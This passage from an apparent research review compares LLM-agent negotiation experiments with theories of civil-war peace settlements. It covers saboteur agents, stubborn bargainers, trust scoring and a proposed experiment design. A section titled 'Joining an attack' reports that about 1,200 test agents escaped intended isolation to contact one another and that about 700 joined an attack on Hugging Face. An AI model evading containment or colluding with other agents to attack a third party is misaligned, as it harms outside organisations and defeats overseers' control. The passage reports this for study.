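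But putting parties back also reduced the number of deals that suited everybody, because each party's demands ruled out some that the others would have accepted. In a new six-party game that the researchers wrote, 34 deals suited everybody, compared with 12 in the original. There the agents satisfied all six parties 81 per cent of the time, as often as in the four-party version of the original game. In another new six-party game, 21 deals suited everybody but the agents found one only 10 per cent of the time. The researchers think this game was harder because nearly every party cared about nearly every issue, which left less to trade.

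Raising the parties' minimum scores had a similar effect without changing the number of parties. As the number of acceptable deals fell from 55 to 30 and then 17, GPT-4's success rate fell from 81 per cent to 65 and then 30. Requiring everyone's consent can reduce the number of acceptable deals just as sharply. In the version of the game used in *Preference Estimation via Opponent Modeling in Multi-Agent Negotiation* (2026), 21 deals satisfy five parties including both veto holders, but only 3 satisfy all six.

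*Can AI Agents Agree?* comes closer to isolating the effect of the number of parties, because its agents have no conflicting aims. They have to settle on one of the numbers they started with, between 0 and 50, and none of them gains by choosing one number over another. Groups of four succeeded in 46.6 per cent of runs and groups of sixteen in 33.3 per cent, so adding parties made agreement harder by itself. Making the group four times as large lowered the success rate by 13 percentage points, whereas going from three parties to six in the negotiation game lowered it by 57. The comparison is rough, since the games and models differ, but it suggests that most of the larger fall came from the extra demands.

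The experiment used two small models from Alibaba's Qwen3 family. The larger reached agreement 67.4 per cent of the time and the smaller 15.8 per cent. The difference between groups of four and sixteen agents was much smaller.

*AI Tour Meeting* (2026) instead keeps the number of agents at three and varies their aims. The agents planned a group trip in 150 meetings, 50 each with aligned, mixed and conflicting preferences. As preferences conflicted more, discussions grew longer, fewer groups reached consensus and more agents were dissatisfied. This supports Jenne's view that the distance between parties matters, although another language model judged the agents' satisfaction. How preferences are distributed may matter too. *Drivers of LLM Consensus Formation Under Competing Incentives* (2026) cites an experiment with people in which groups agreed more often when a well-connected minority held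 the rival preference than when opinion was evenly split.

Negotiations between two agents offer a loose comparison. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), pairs of agents bargained over supply contracts with private information and reached a deal 98.9 per cent of the time. They took about three rounds on average, compared with 1.25 for ideal bargainers. With the delay taken into account, the agents kept 66 per cent of the possible gains, while ideal bargainers would have kept 96. Private information therefore mostly delayed agreement in these negotiations and seldom prevented it.

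### A saboteur and two stubborn bargainers

Sarker, Choudhury and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough*, ran a harder version of the negotiation game with newer models. Five parties took turns proposing one of 1,024 possible packages, and the others voted. A deal needed the support of four parties, including the proposer, and the talks failed if there was no deal after 15 rounds. One party secretly wanted no deal. In the main set of games, two of the other four were told to bargain hard, giving way only when the rest seemed unlikely to offer more. Each game had 8 to 10 packages that met the minimum of all four honest parties.

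Formally, no party has a veto, because a deal can pass with one party opposed. But once the saboteur votes no, the other four must all vote yes, so each of them can block the deal.

The result depended mostly on which model played. With the same rules and roles, and with the models reasoning before they answered, agreement rates were:

| Model | Agreement | Deals in which a party accepted less than its minimum |
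|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast (xAI) | 41.5% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (Google) | 47.0% | 0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash (DeepSeek) | 94.5% | 0.5% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini (OpenAI) | 95.5% | 14.7% |

GPT-5.4 Mini's agents reached some agreements by giving away too much. Without the reasoning step, their agreement rate rose to 99.5 per cent and their rate of bad deals to 67.8 per cent. DeepSeek's agents almost never gave away too much, so a saboteur and two hard bargainers need not prevent a sound settlement. Every game included a saboteur, so the figures cannot show how much its presence reduced agreement.

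The Grok and Gemini groups failed largely because their hard bargainers held out, rejecting 81 and 72 per cent respectively of the offers that met their own minimum. Only about one in ten of the honest parties' proposals that suited all four of them passed, and when the groups did agree, they took more than 12 of the 15 rounds on average. The agents also lost nothing by delaying as long as they settled before the last round, which made waiting much more attractive than it is in a war.

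This is closer to a misjudgement than to the deliberate holding out in Cunningham's theory. Sarker and colleagues read the agents' private reasoning and found that when a hard bargainer held the deciding vote, it noticed this in only 0.8 per cent of cases. Often it had correctly identified the saboteur, but took the saboteur's opposition as proof that the deal would fail anyway.

### Leaving the saboteur out

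Sarker and colleagues had the same five agents play 20 different games in a row, and in some conditions each agent kept a trust score for each of the others. By the fifth game, agents gave the saboteur the lowest score in at least 82.5 per cent of assessments. Keeping these scores did not by itself significantly raise agreement. When the researchers also told the agents how to use the scores, Grok groups reached agreement 9 to 23 percentage points more often than groups with no scores. Gemini groups did not improve significantly in the main set of games.

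Random scores did not produce the same gains, so the agents needed accurate information as well as advice. Scores and advice also changed how the agents built coalitions. Without trust scores, at most 13 per cent of the proposals that the researchers examined aimed to pass without the distrusted party's vote, compared with between 41 and 52 per cent with scores and advice. These were deliberately partial agreements, and they worked because the excluded party could only vote and could not attack the others after they had signed.

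The scores sometimes marked the wrong party as untrustworthy. When Gemini agents rated one another by a fixed list of behaviours, most of their votes on proposals from distrusted parties were on proposals from honest hard bargainers, and only 27 to 30 per cent were on the saboteur's. Outside powers can make the same mistake when they have to tell a limited spoiler from a total one.

Suspicion can also do harm when there is no saboteur. In *Can AI Agents Agree?*, the larger Qwen3 model succeeded in 75.4 per cent of runs when the instructions did not mention saboteurs, but in 59.1 per cent when they said that some might be present, though none were. Adding even one real saboteur to eight honest agents sharply reduced success, mainly because the groups ran out of time; they rarely settled on a wrong answer.

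Computer scientists proved decades ago that a group whose members can all communicate with each other can reach agreement despite one saboteur if it has at least four members, and despite three if it has at least ten. *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI* (2026) reports that language-model agents can fail to agree even when the number of saboteurs is well within these limits and a suitable procedure would succeed. A fixed procedure may therefore help more than a better negotiator when agents only need to pick a common answer. The theorem does not help parties that cannot find an outcome they all prefer to fighting.

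### Joining an attack

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the AI evaluation organisation METR, describes how about 1,200 agents that OpenAI was testing made contact with one another in July 2026, although the company had meant to keep them apart. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Nobody had told them to cooperate. The vast majority of those in contact with the group at the time took part, so the remaining 500 should not be counted as refusals.

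### How far the results apply to factions

In most of these experiments, one model played every party, so the parties had separate aims but shared the model's habits. Five Grok agents share one model's stubbornness, while five real factions would probably be stubborn to different degrees and for different reasons. Mixed groups can behave differently. When Abdelnabi and colleagues gave the company's role to GPT-3.5 and left the other five to GPT-4, the success rate fell from 81 to 50 per cent.

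Training may also make agents behave differently from commanders. *Drivers of LLM Consensus Formation Under Competing Incentives* raises the possibility that models trained to respect human values put people's preferences ahead of their own. If so, an agent told to lead a faction might give in sooner than a person would.

The agents in these experiments play for points. In the negotiation games, a party that refuses a deal receives a guaranteed minimum score. In a civil war, what a faction can get by refusing can fall as others sign, as happened to Burundi's FNL. Welfare Diplomacy lets players take one another's territory, but a defeated agent loses only its score in that game.

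The games are also short, and the agents know when they will end. A limit of fifteen rounds or ten game years pushes the parties towards a deal, but civil wars have no such deadline. Most of the groups are also too small to show much about shifting alliances. *Coalition Formation in LLM Agent Networks* (2026) quotes a criticism that studies limited to two or three agents cannot examine coalitions.

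The hostile parties were hostile because the researchers told them to be. The experiments can therefore measure how a saboteur affects a group, but not whether an agent left out of a deal would become a spoiler without being told to, which is the question that matters for peace agreements.

### An experiment that would test the pattern

A direct test would have groups of agents fight over a prize of 100 until they settle. Every faction would lose some of its forces in each round without a settlement, and a faction with no forces left would drop out with nothing. The game would stop at a random moment, so no faction could wait for a known last round. A settlement would require the factions to give up their forces in stages, which would recreate Walter's problem of trust during disarmament.

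To isolate the effect of the number of factions, the researchers would have to keep the amount to be shared constant. Five factions that each expected to lose 3 by fighting would have 15 to share, as the three did in the earlier example. If every faction claimed all 15 on top of what it expected to get by fighting, the five would claim 160 in total and the three 130. The five would therefore have to give up more of their claims to reach a deal, though they would gain the same total from it.

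The experiment should vary three other things separately:

- **Vetoes.** In some groups of five, two factions would depend on an ally's supplies and could not fight on without them. Cunningham's theory predicts that these groups would settle about as fast as groups of three. If they took as long as groups with five independent factions, the number of parties would matter more than the number of vetoes.
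- **Aims.** Some groups would divide money, while others would choose one policy on a scale from 0 to 100. Their preferred policies would be close together in some games and far apart in others, to test Jenne's objection and Gallop's model.
- **Consent.** In half of the games a settlement would need every faction's signature. In the other half any factions could make peace with one another and turn their forces on the rest, as governments do in Driscoll's and Nilsson's cases.

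The agents should run on models from different companies, and the researchers should rotate the models among the factions. A role described only in a prompt may wear off during a long negotiation, so each agent would also need training in its own faction's aims. *Digital Pantheon* (2026) trained agents in each Belgian political party's commitments so that they would stay consistent over long coalition talks. The researchers would not instruct any agent to hold out or sabotage anything, so any such behaviour would come from the situation.

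The researchers would record the order in which factions signed and how far each faction's terms exceeded its minimum. If the last to sign did no better than the first, holding out for better terms would poorly explain the delay. They would also record whether excluded factions attacked the agreement and whether the signatories then resumed fighting each other. Groups of people should play the same game to help determine whether an unexpected result comes from the agents or the rules.

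The experiment would need about 80 games for each combination of conditions to have a good chance of detecting a fall in agreement from 80 to 60 per cent. That is four times as many as Abdelnabi and colleagues ran. The researchers would also have to repeat the experiment with several sets of models, because agreement in Sarker and colleagues' game depended heavily on the model.
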